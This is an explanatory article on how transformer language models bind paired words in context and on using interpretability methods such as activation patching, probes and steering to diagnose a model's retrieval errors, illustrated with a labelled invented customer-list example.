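# Using findings about how transformers connect words to debug language models and explain their errors

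## How transformers connect words

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in a text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. To answer questions about a text, it has to track which words belong together, such as which job goes with which person, whom "she" refers to, or what a box contains after someone has moved things around. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that works out what computations a trained network performs, have traced how some models make these connections in some kinds of sentence. Their findings are useful for dealing with a model's mistakes, since a wrong answer can be a wrong connection, in which the model returns a name that occurs in the text but goes with something else.

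"Pete loves jam. Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" is about the shortest text in which a language model can connect the wrong words. The right answer is Ann. Pete fits the grammar just as well, and no fact from the model's training favours either name, so only the pairing in the text shows which answer is right. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses nearly the same sentences to study how language models retrieve paired words.

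### From tokens to an answer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, meaning a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in the largest. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. The running vector at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, but whatever one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. For one position and one layer, the update is

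new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, so it cannot connect "Ann" and "pie". Attention heads connect them by copying information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel.

To move information to a position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at that position and every earlier one by two other matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value for each position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is large when the two vectors line up, and converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, determine how much information comes from each position. The head uses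 them to compute a weighted sum of the values, which carry the information, then multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position.

Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the residual stream at "Ann" can hold nothing about the later word "pie", while heads at "pie" can bring in information about Ann. At the last token, the model can draw on the whole question, and the residual stream there has to favour "Ann" over "Pete". One more matrix turns that vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "Ann" exceeds the logit for "Pete" by d, then "Ann" is e^d times as probable, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1.

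Researchers in this area often use two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information, such as "Ann goes with pie", from a model's internal activations. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model uses it.

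A head's attention pattern shows the weights, but not what the values carried or whether any later layer used them. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a token with a high weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. In BERT, an older transformer, separator tokens get very large weights, but changing those weights doesn't change the prediction. Tokens that get little attention can also have large effects. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a small transformer that works on sequences from number theory. The input position with the largest effect under intervention, number 31, gets almost no attention, while number 11, one of the two that get the most, is not among the ten most influential. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes earlier experiments in which removing low-attention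 tokens sometimes severely damaged the output. Attention maps are fine as a source of guesses, and people still use them for debugging, as *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes.

### A circuit that finds the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of a model connecting words. It studies GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

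A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does roughly this. They traced it backwards from the logits, but it is easier to follow in the order the model runs it.

The process starts at the second "John", where *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record its position. *Induction heads* reach the same result indirectly. *Previous token heads* have already copied information about the first "John" to the token after it, and the induction heads match the second "John" to that token. Either way, the residual stream at the second "John" then indicates that the name has occurred before, and where.

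At the final word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* read this signal (S stands for the subject, John). They write it into the queries of the next group, the *name mover heads*, turning those heads' attention away from John. The name movers attend to names and copy whatever they attend to. With John suppressed, Mary receives 59% of their attention on average. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

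An attention map may not reveal what information a head passes on. The S-inhibition heads, for example, attend to the second "John" but mainly pass on the position of the first, which they barely attend to.

Of the two remaining groups, *negative name mover heads* do the reverse of the name movers and make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the training penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The team discovered *backup name mover heads* when it disabled all of the name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the name movers' role. A component may therefore matter even if disabling it has little effect.

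The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the team replaced the activity of every attention head outside its 26 heads with its average and left the MLPs intact. But the team also looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So the model has ways of doing this task that the circuit leaves out.

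### Binding IDs

Elimination does not help with Pete and Ann, because each name occurs once. The model must link "Ann" to "pie". Researchers call this link a binding, and it has to form in the activations as the model processes the text, because the pairing appears nowhere else.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model tags both members of a pair with the same index. Call the person the entity e, the food the attribute a, and the index k. The activations at the two tokens are then

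Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a vector representing the person, and f_A(a) is a vector representing the food. The binding IDs, b_E(k) and b_A(k), are vectors that depend only on the index k. Pete and jam both have k = 0, while Ann and pie both have k = 1. To answer a question about Ann, the model retrieves the food whose index matches hers.

If that is right, exchanging the indices should exchange the answers without moving the words. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30b with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, for example, and then ask which city one of them lives in. A binding ID can't be observed by itself, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. They subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. The effects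 of the country names cancel out in the average, which leaves the difference between the binding IDs, b_A(1) − b_A(0). They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, so that France carried Bob's index and Thailand carried Alice's. They did the same for the people. The table gives the accuracy, scored against the original pairing.

| Change to the activations | Asked about Alice | Asked about Bob |
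|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' indices | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's indices | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same swaps with random vectors of equal length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero is more informative here than one near 50% would be, because it shows that the model was consistently giving the answer for the wrong person, as the formula predicts, rather than guessing. Moving both sides of the pair together restored the correct answers. The random vectors rule out the possibility that any change of this size would have the same effect.

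Those questions name a person and ask for a place, whereas "Who loves pie?" names a food and asks for a person. Feng and Steinhardt also tested questions that ask for a person, using triples of name, country and hobby and questions like "Who from Italy likes hunting?" Swapping one side lowered accuracy from 1.00 to between 0.01 and 0.03, and swapping both restored it to 0.99.

The index also depends on more than which words are close together. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people appeared to have traded places, the answers hardly changed. However, a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues, summarised in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), found that the index encodes order of mention. They located a small set of directions in the activations that encodes whether a pair came first, second and so on, and they could re-pair an entity by changing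 the activations along those directions. The two results are compatible if the model derives the index from word order and then relies on the index.

Binding IDs carry over well between tasks. With three pairs in the context, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in the capitals task with IDs from a task with the sentence pattern "likes eating the". Accuracy was 0.80, against 0.88 with the task's own IDs and about 0.30 with none. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. The mechanism is not universal, however, since in a multiple-choice task the Tulu-13b model tied each answer letter directly to its option, with no ID in between.

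Researchers have more recently begun to ask why models develop such tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and found that the diversity of the training data determined whether a binding-ID mechanism appeared. Architecture made no difference, and even MLPs, which have no attention, showed a sign of the mechanism.

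### The lookback mechanism

A shared index marks Ann and pie as a pair, but the model still has to get from the index to the word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how it does this, based mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The test stories have two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

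The mechanism depends on two copies of the same reference information. One copy, the *address*, sits in an earlier token's residual stream alongside the *payload*, the information to be retrieved. The other copy, the *pointer*, moves to a later token, where an attention head turns the pointer into its query and the address into a key. Because the query and key match, the head attends to the earlier token and brings the payload forward as its value. This works like dereferencing a pointer in a program.

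In the Carla story the model does this twice. The reference information consists of ordering IDs, the tags that Dai and colleagues had found for marking first and second. At the token "coffee", the address holds the tags of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the tag "second drink". The question supplies a pointer with the tags of Carla and the cup, which fetches "second drink" to the final token. That tag then becomes the next pointer, matches the same tag at "coffee", and fetches the word "coffee". For Pete and Ann, the corresponding steps would lead from "pie" in the question to "second pair" and then to "Ann".

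The best evidence comes from an intervention by Prakash and colleagues. They ran the model on a second story in which Carla came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was tea. They then copied the residual stream at the last token of that run into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. After layer 56, the copy changed the answer from coffee to tea in all 80 test cases, so by then the vector held the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to *beer*, which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original, as tea is in the second. At those layers the vector must have carried something like "the first drink", and it is hard to think of another explanation that would predict this result.

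When the story says that one character can watch the other, a third lookback brings in information about the observed character. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what its payload contains. They also found the main pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Retrieval by order works well for two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models combine it with other mechanisms when the list is longer.

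### Three uses, and what they have in common

The most direct use of these findings is debugging. Suppose a model wrongly says that Pete loves pie. The mechanisms suggest three places to check. The tags on the two pairs may be too similar, the pointer at the last token may carry the wrong tag, or the right name may be retrieved but outweighed by some other influence on the logits. When tags were too similar, Feng and Steinhardt saw accuracy drop to about 50% with two pairs. Interventions should give different results in each of the three cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) takes a similar approach, looking for signs of failure inside GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. It reports 79.7% accuracy on that task, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' work, probably because its stricter measure requires the right name to score higher than every other token, not just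 the other name.

Researchers can also use a known mechanism to decide what to look for in a model that nobody has studied, which saves a great deal of searching. The new model may not have the mechanism. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a test for a pointer at one token in six open models that handle both images and text. Copying the activation at that token redirected the answer in 65.5% to 84.0% of cases in four of the models. In the other two, it did so in 30.5% and 38.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

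The evidence is weakest for using these mechanisms to explain an error to somebody else, such as a user or an auditor. Researchers found most of them using prompts that the model answers correctly. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, and they excluded twelve of fifteen models because they did not reach 80% accuracy in both versions of the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain errors. Standard scores leave that question open because errors are rare in its data. The model gets 463 of the 42,584 training prompts for the Mary-and-John task wrong, so a circuit could reproduce none of those errors and still agree with the model on almost 99% of prompts.

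All three uses are limited because each finding describes particular models on particular prompts, and it can stop being true after changes that look trivial. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt of the Mary-and-John type. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, according to whether the right name came first or second. Both clusters use head 9.9, one of the name movers, but the signals that steer it differ sharply. When the right name comes second, the head responds to a feature that marks the second item of a pair. When the right name comes first, it responds to more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the order of the names mattered less than the wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then". Findings can also differ between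 models in the same family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names at all.

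## Turning a wrong answer into something measurable

If the order of two names can change which circuit a model uses, a complaint like "the assistant mixes up our customers" is too vague to investigate. An experiment needs the exact prompt, the right answer, the specific wrong answer, and a measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other.

This example and its numbers are invented. A shop pastes a list of 20 customers, each with one product, into a prompt and asks a language model what one of them ordered. Asked about Karen, the eleventh customer, the model names the product on the next line, which Louis ordered.

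```
Paul: desk
Grace: coat
Simon: radio
Diana: ring
Victor: bike
Alice: mirror
Oscar: phone
Maria: chair
Henry: book
Tina: camera
Karen: lamp
Louis: clock
Peter: guitar
Emma: watch
James: table
Sarah: knife
David: hat
Laura: piano
Frank: shirt
Helen: bag
What did Karen order? Karen ordered the
```

The prompt stops just before the product, so the model's next token should be its answer. The correct answer is "lamp", but the model answers "clock".

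### Cheap causes first

The shop's engineer starts by saving the full text given to the model, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents, along with the sampling settings and the exact model version. The version matters even with open models, because the files behind a name can change. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors much like Karen's in 16 open models without pinning the versions, and they warn that a rerun may not match exactly.

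Chatbots usually sample each token at random according to its probability, so a model can give a wrong answer even when it scores the right one higher. Turning off the randomness fixes that kind of error, which makes it easy to check for. It doesn't fix this one, because the model scores the wrong answer higher. The logit is 15.1 for "clock" and 14.2 for "lamp", which makes "clock" e^0.9, or about 2.5 times, as probable. With the randomness on, the model would still say "lamp" in up to 29% of attempts, so one correct retry means very little.

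The prompt may be at fault. The list could contain two Karens, or the software may have cut it short to save space. If the prompt is sound, a colleague who sees nothing else should be able to answer "lamp". Tokenisation can also cause errors, for example when two unusual surnames begin with the same token. Printing the tokens will reveal this.

### When the error happens

A single failure could be a quirk of the words "Karen" and "clock", so the engineer writes a script that draws new names and products for every list. This keeps associations from the model's training from helping or hurting. Ravulapalli and colleagues took the same precaution. The script then varies one thing at a time, with 200 lists for each row of the table (again, all invented).

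| List and question | Right product | Next line's product | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 customers, question about the 11th | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 20 customers, question about the 1st | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 20 customers, question about the 20th | 98% | – | 2% |
| 5 customers, question about the 3rd | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| The same 5, with filler to match the length of 20 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 customers, 11th, 500 words between list and question | 69% | 17% | 14% |

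The row with filler is there because adding groups to a list also makes the text longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with sentences that named nobody, until each was as long as a list of 20. The number of groups mattered much more than the length of the text.

Their work is also the basis for the invented case. When they altered the signal for a pair's position in a list of 20, answers for the middle of the list scattered around the position the altered signal indicated. A blurred position signal could well produce Karen's error, but so could other things.

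A model that is right 71% of the time is useful to study because it supplies both failures and successes to compare them with. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) advise in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that a model should generally do a task well, including on counterfactual inputs, before anyone analyses how it does it. GPT-2 small got 92% of their Mary-and-John prompts right but only 6% of some easy multiple-choice questions about the color of an object. It probably has no working connection for the second task, so looking for a faulty one would be pointless.

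### Building the counterfactual input

Activation patching, the main way to locate an error inside a model, copies activations between runs on two prompts. It can trace only what differs between those prompts, so the choice of the second prompt largely decides what the experiment is about. To study the link between Karen and her product, the engineer swaps two products and leaves everything else alone:

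```
Karen: clock
Louis: lamp
```

The right answer is now "clock", but the model outputs "lamp". It still outputs the word from the next line, so a general preference for "clock" can't explain the error.

Both prompts have the same number of tokens, which matters because patching usually works position by position. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing key words with similar ones of equal token length rather than adding random noise to the key words' vectors. On the Mary-and-John task, the name mover heads worked as usual after a word swap, with the two names' roles exchanged, but after noise their attention to the two names was 0.26 and 0.21. The noise removed the information and apparently also damaged the mechanism.

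Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list what different changes to a Mary-and-John sentence can test. A similar list for Karen's error looks like this:

| Change to the original prompt | Right answer | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the products on lines 11 and 12 | clock | Which product goes with Karen |
| Ask about Louis | clock | The name in the question |
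| Swap lines 11 and 12 entirely | lamp | The order of the two pairs |
| Swap lines 4 and 12 entirely | lamp | Who comes after Karen |
| Replace "lamp" with "sofa" | sofa | The product itself |

Swapping lines 4 and 12 is especially helpful for this complaint because it puts Diana's ring just below Karen's lamp. If the model now answers "ring", it is using the next line. If it still answers "clock", it is more likely confusing Karen with Louis.

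Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended this idea of making rival explanations predict different answers. Their first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second run into the first. If that activation carried Ann's position in the list (second), the model should answer "jam". If it carried her name, the answer should be "ale", and if it pointed directly at the word "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the copied activation had no effect.

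Even that design could not rule out that the activation already held the finished answer, since that would also produce "pie". So they built another pair of prompts in which the second answer, "cod", appears nowhere in the first prompt. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to there, so the model would say "cod" only if the copied activation held the finished answer. The model did not say "cod" when they copied the activation at the layer under study, but it did when they copied it one layer later.

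### The logit difference

The usual metric is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one:

LD = logit(lamp) − logit(clock)

The logit difference (LD) is the logit for "lamp" minus the logit for "clock". On the original prompt, it is 14.2 − 15.1 = −0.9. On the counterfactual prompt, it is 15.0 − 14.3 = +0.7. The engineer subtracts in the same order both times, even though "clock" is the right answer to the second prompt, so that the two numbers are on the same scale.

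A single logit is hard to interpret because adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between the wrong answer's logit and the right answer's logit isn't affected by such a shift. It also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favors product names in general.

Probability is easier to explain but more likely to mislead as a metric. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. Probability also can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda used it, they overlooked a head that harms performance, because the right name's probability was already down to 3% and had almost no room to drop. Accuracy misses every change too small to alter the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most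 when the metrics disagree.

To judge the size of an effect, researchers often rescale it so that 0 means no change and 1 means a full shift to the other prompt's behavior:

effect = (LD after the change − LD original) / (LD counterfactual − LD original)

If some intervention on the original run moves LD from −0.9 to −0.1, the effect is 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%.

This score can be badly wrong. Suppose an intervention damages the model so much that both logits drop to 9.0. LD is then 0 and the effect is 56%, even though the model can no longer tell the products apart. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive. The remedy is to check each answer's logit as well as LD.

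### When two tokens are not enough

The formula assumes one right token and one wrong token. If "lamp" and "light" are both acceptable, the engineer can add their probabilities and compare the logarithm of the total with the logarithm of the wrong answers' total probability. There may also be several wrong answers. In 12% of the lists, the model gave neither Karen's product nor the next line's, and "lamp" can score higher than "clock" but lower than "camera". For lists, it is safer to keep the scores of all 20 products, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.

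Longer answers need more care. "Desk lamp" and "desk clock" start with the same word, so a comparison at the first token finds nothing. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares whole responses instead:

Δ log p = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it depends on length and phrasing as well as the product. The two responses should therefore differ only in the product. Another option is to force a short answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) puts the same five answer options in both prompts. This changes the task, so the engineer would have to check that the error still occurs.

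Long reasoning is the hardest case. If the model first writes that Karen's line says "clock", the mistake has already happened before the final answer, and the logit difference there mostly measures how well the model copies its own text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, get around this by feeding the model the same written response under two prompts and comparing the next-token probabilities at every point in the response. The prompts can differ in length.

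They tried this on moral disputes, with and without a suggestion that the person asking was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%, but they found explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 responses, so someone reading the reasoning would often have missed its influence. The comparison shows where changing the prompt changes the answer, but not which answer is right.

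### Setting cases aside

An engineer who looks inside the model will have thousands of combinations of layer, position and prompt to try. *PatchLens* (2026) describes such sweeps as normal research practice. Some combinations will look important by chance, so the engineer needs to set test cases aside before starting the search.

Ravulapalli and colleagues split 600 trials per run into three equal parts. They used one part to fit their probes, another to choose the layer, and the last 200 trials only to report results. Before starting, they decided not to report accuracy on failures for any model with fewer than 30 expected failures in the test part. With 30 failures, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The rule excluded two of their 16 models, one of which made only about 4 errors in 200 trials. At Karen's position, a 17% error rate over 200 lists should give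 34 next-line errors, just above the minimum of 30.

Reshuffling the same words makes a weak test. Mueller and colleagues' private Mary-and-John test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public one. The shop's engineer could likewise set aside some names, products and a different layout, and write down the metric and the expected result before looking at them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a circuit as including transfer to held-out examples.

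### Is it worth looking inside?

The shop probably doesn't need to examine the model's internals. It could look up Karen's order in its database, or retrieve only her line and put that in the prompt. It could also tell the model to quote the customer's line before answering, or fine-tune the model on similar lists. If one of these raises accuracy from 71% to 99% on the held-out lists, the engineer can reasonably stop.

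Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability should have to beat such ordinary methods. They cite the AxBench benchmark, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. The case for internal analysis is stronger when ordinary methods fail or break something else, when the team has to predict errors it hasn't seen yet, or when someone needs to know why an error happened.

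Patching can take a lot of compute because testing k components on n examples requires on the order of n × k runs of the model (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). For 200 prompts and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 28,800 runs. Llama-3-70B has 5,120 heads, so the same experiment takes just over a million. There are faster approximations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one that scores every component with only two forward passes and one backward pass.

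The choice of measurement may depend on how much access a team has to the model. Some closed models return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which are enough to compute a logit difference and run every behavioral test above. Probes and patching require the activations, which in practice means having the weights. A team that uses a closed model can instead study an open one that makes the same error on the same lists, though the cause may be different.

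## Checking whether the model holds the right answer internally

Suppose the shop runs an open model, so its engineer can read the activations. The model may answer "clock" for Karen either because it never linked her to the lamp or because it made the link and didn't use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues call an unused link a *legible failure*, because a probe can still read the right answer from the activations. If the link is missing, the model probably needs the information in a better form, such as a shorter list. If the link is there, a monitor might catch the error as it happens, or a change to the activations might correct it.

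### Training a probe and scoring it on failures

Let h be the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, in one chosen layer. For each product p that the engineer's script can draw, a linear probe has a vector w_p and a number b_p, and it scores the product as

s_p = w_p · h + b_p

The scores become probabilities the same way logits do. Training adjusts the vectors until the right product tends to score highest, while the model stays frozen. The labels come from the lists, so for Karen the label is "lamp" whatever the model answered.

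The probe's overall accuracy is nearly useless for checking whether the model holds the right answer internally. The model is right on 71% of the lists, so a probe that had only learned to predict the model's answer would also be right 71% of the time. That probe would score zero on the lists the model gets wrong, so Ravulapalli and colleagues score their probes only on those lists.

Choosing the layer on the same errors used to test the probe can also inflate the probe's measured accuracy. Suppose an engineer tries a worthless probe, which guesses among the 20 products, at 40 layers on the same 34 next-line errors. If the layers were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them got 5 or more right, an accuracy of about 15% when the true rate is 5%. Neighboring layers hold similar vectors, so the real inflation is smaller, but choosing the layer on separate lists avoids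 it altogether. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' study, the chosen layer ranged from halfway to 92% of the way through the model, and in 10 of 16 models it changed when they repeated the run with new random seeds.

The baseline matters too. For Karen it is 5%, the success rate of guessing among the listed products. A poorly chosen metric can also make a probe look better than it is. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which probes for the contents of boxes, warns that its own accuracy measure can be too high if the probes always predict that an object is absent.

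Say the probe gives Karen's product in 16 of the 34 errors (another invented number). That is far above 5%, but it doesn't prove a precise link between Karen and her product. If the activations held only a rough position around line 11, a probe could pick among three neighboring products and be right a third of the time. The engineer should also count how often the probe gives the products on nearby lines.

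### What the probes found in 16 models

Ravulapalli and colleagues' prompts list eight nouns, each paired with an action word. The list is followed by 64 random tokens as interference, then a question about one of the nouns. An answer counts as right if the correct word has the highest logit among the 25 action words in the pool. Guessing from the whole pool would be right 4% of the time, but they compare the probes with the stricter 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight action words in the prompt.

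The models range from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe found the right word in 32% of failures on average, 19.6 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6). Results varied widely between models, as this selection shows.

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on the model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 69% | 52% |
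| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 28% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 27% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26% | 64% |
| Pythia-410M | 11% | 8% |

The probe recovers most of the answers that Pythia-1.4B misses, but hardly more of the answers that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B misses than guessing would. An engineer who saw only the outputs would have no reason to treat the two models differently, because they look equally bad.

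The 32% also includes lucky guesses. If the probe always succeeds when the link is present and guesses among the eight words when it isn't, then about 22% of failures were legible (0.196 / 0.875). This estimate is rough because a real probe will also miss some links. The score is an average over failures, so it doesn't show which errors were legible.

Across the 14 models, legible failures were more common in models that did better on the task (a rank correlation of 0.63). Most of the rare errors of strong models might therefore be legible. This is a guess because the two strongest models in the study made too few errors to measure, and all 16 are well behind the best models of late 2026.

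A probe could beat 12.5% on failures without reading any link. If a model tends to fail on questions about the end of the list, for example, a probe that always gave the last word would do well on those failures. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignores the question gives the same word every time, so it is right once in eight. The actual probes' answers changed with the question in 15 of 16 models, beating that rate by 37.1 points on average. The exception was Pythia-410M, which also had the worst probe score on failures. This control includes questions the model answers correctly, so it is better evidence of what the probes read in general than of what they read on failures.

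The main result also held in a second implementation that shared no analysis code with the first. With four pairs and no interference, the probes recovered 47% to 80% of the missed answers in eight models, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

### Could the probe be doing the work?

A probe learns from labels, so it may work out the answer itself instead of reading one the model has computed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes this as a growing worry about probes in general. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure it.

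Take a probe that reads parts of speech. For the control task, every word gets a random tag, perhaps "adverb" for "desk", and keeps it throughout. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

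A probe with 95% accuracy on the real tags and 90% on the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy would be weak evidence about the model. Simple probes are usually preferable because they have less capacity to memorise.

Even a linear probe can memorise a lot. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a probe for 25 words has about 100,000 weights, and Ravulapalli and colleagues started with only 200 training examples. They drew new pairs for every trial, so memorising pairs didn't help their probes. The shop's real order history would be a poor training set, because if Karen buys a lamp every month, the probe can learn to associate "Karen" with "lamp" and be right without reading anything from the list.

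### Testing whether the information can change the answer

Even a sound probe can't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. They pushed the residual stream at the last token away from the model's answer and toward the probe's:

h_new = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

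Here μ_probe is the average activation over the training trials where the probe's word was correct, μ_model is the same average for the model's word, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. In Karen's case the vector would point from "clock" to "lamp". The test is "self-gated" in the sense that nobody has to supply the right answer, and nothing changes when the probe and the model agree.

They ran it on eight models with six pairs per list and 256 tokens of code-like filler. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 16.8 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 28.0). The gain was 43.0 points in Pythia-1.4B, from 32.3% to 75.2%, and 0.7 points in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time.

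The averages include correct answers that steering made wrong because the probe had misread them. Between 3% and 36% of correct answers were lost this way, depending on the model, with the largest share in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Per 1,000 questions, steering corrected about 211 wrong answers and made about 115 correct ones wrong.

Pushing the activations the same distance in a random direction repaired only 2% to 18% of failures, so the gains depend on the direction of the push. Pushing toward the true answer instead of the probe's prediction repaired every failure in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. That model's activations at the chosen layer and position have little control over its answer, so even a perfect probe would leave most of its failures unrepaired.

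The results show that the probe's reading can change the answer, but they do not explain why the model did not use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how sensitive the output is to the relevant direction and found no drop when the model fails, so reduced sensitivity does not seem to explain the failures.

They also wrote the probe's answer into the prompt, just before the question. In six models this raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average, while inserting a wrong word in the same format lowered it by 9.6. But accuracy fell by 5.3 points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was already right 94% of the time.

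The steering result is fragile in other ways. In the second implementation, which intervened at a fixed layer and position, steering repaired 25% to 59% of failures in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Even steering with the true answer repaired no more than 38% in those four. The study also cites work on a clinical task in which similar interventions failed despite accurate internal representations.

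The probe works poorly when orders change. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, or a pair applied only within a stated part of the text, the probe's accuracy on failures fell close to the guessing rate. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones didn't help. If the shop's prompt includes lines like "Karen changed her order to a sofa", a probe that works on static lists may find nothing.

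### Flagging errors by disagreement

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them is a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues turned this into a score:

c = probe confidence × (+1 if the probe and the model agree, −1 if they disagree)

If the probe gives "lamp" with a confidence of 0.8 and the model answers "clock", c is −0.8. They judged the score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

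Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better at detecting errors than the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the model's two highest logits. With the sign, the score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.126) and 0.065 higher than that of sampling 16 answers and checking how often the most common one came up.

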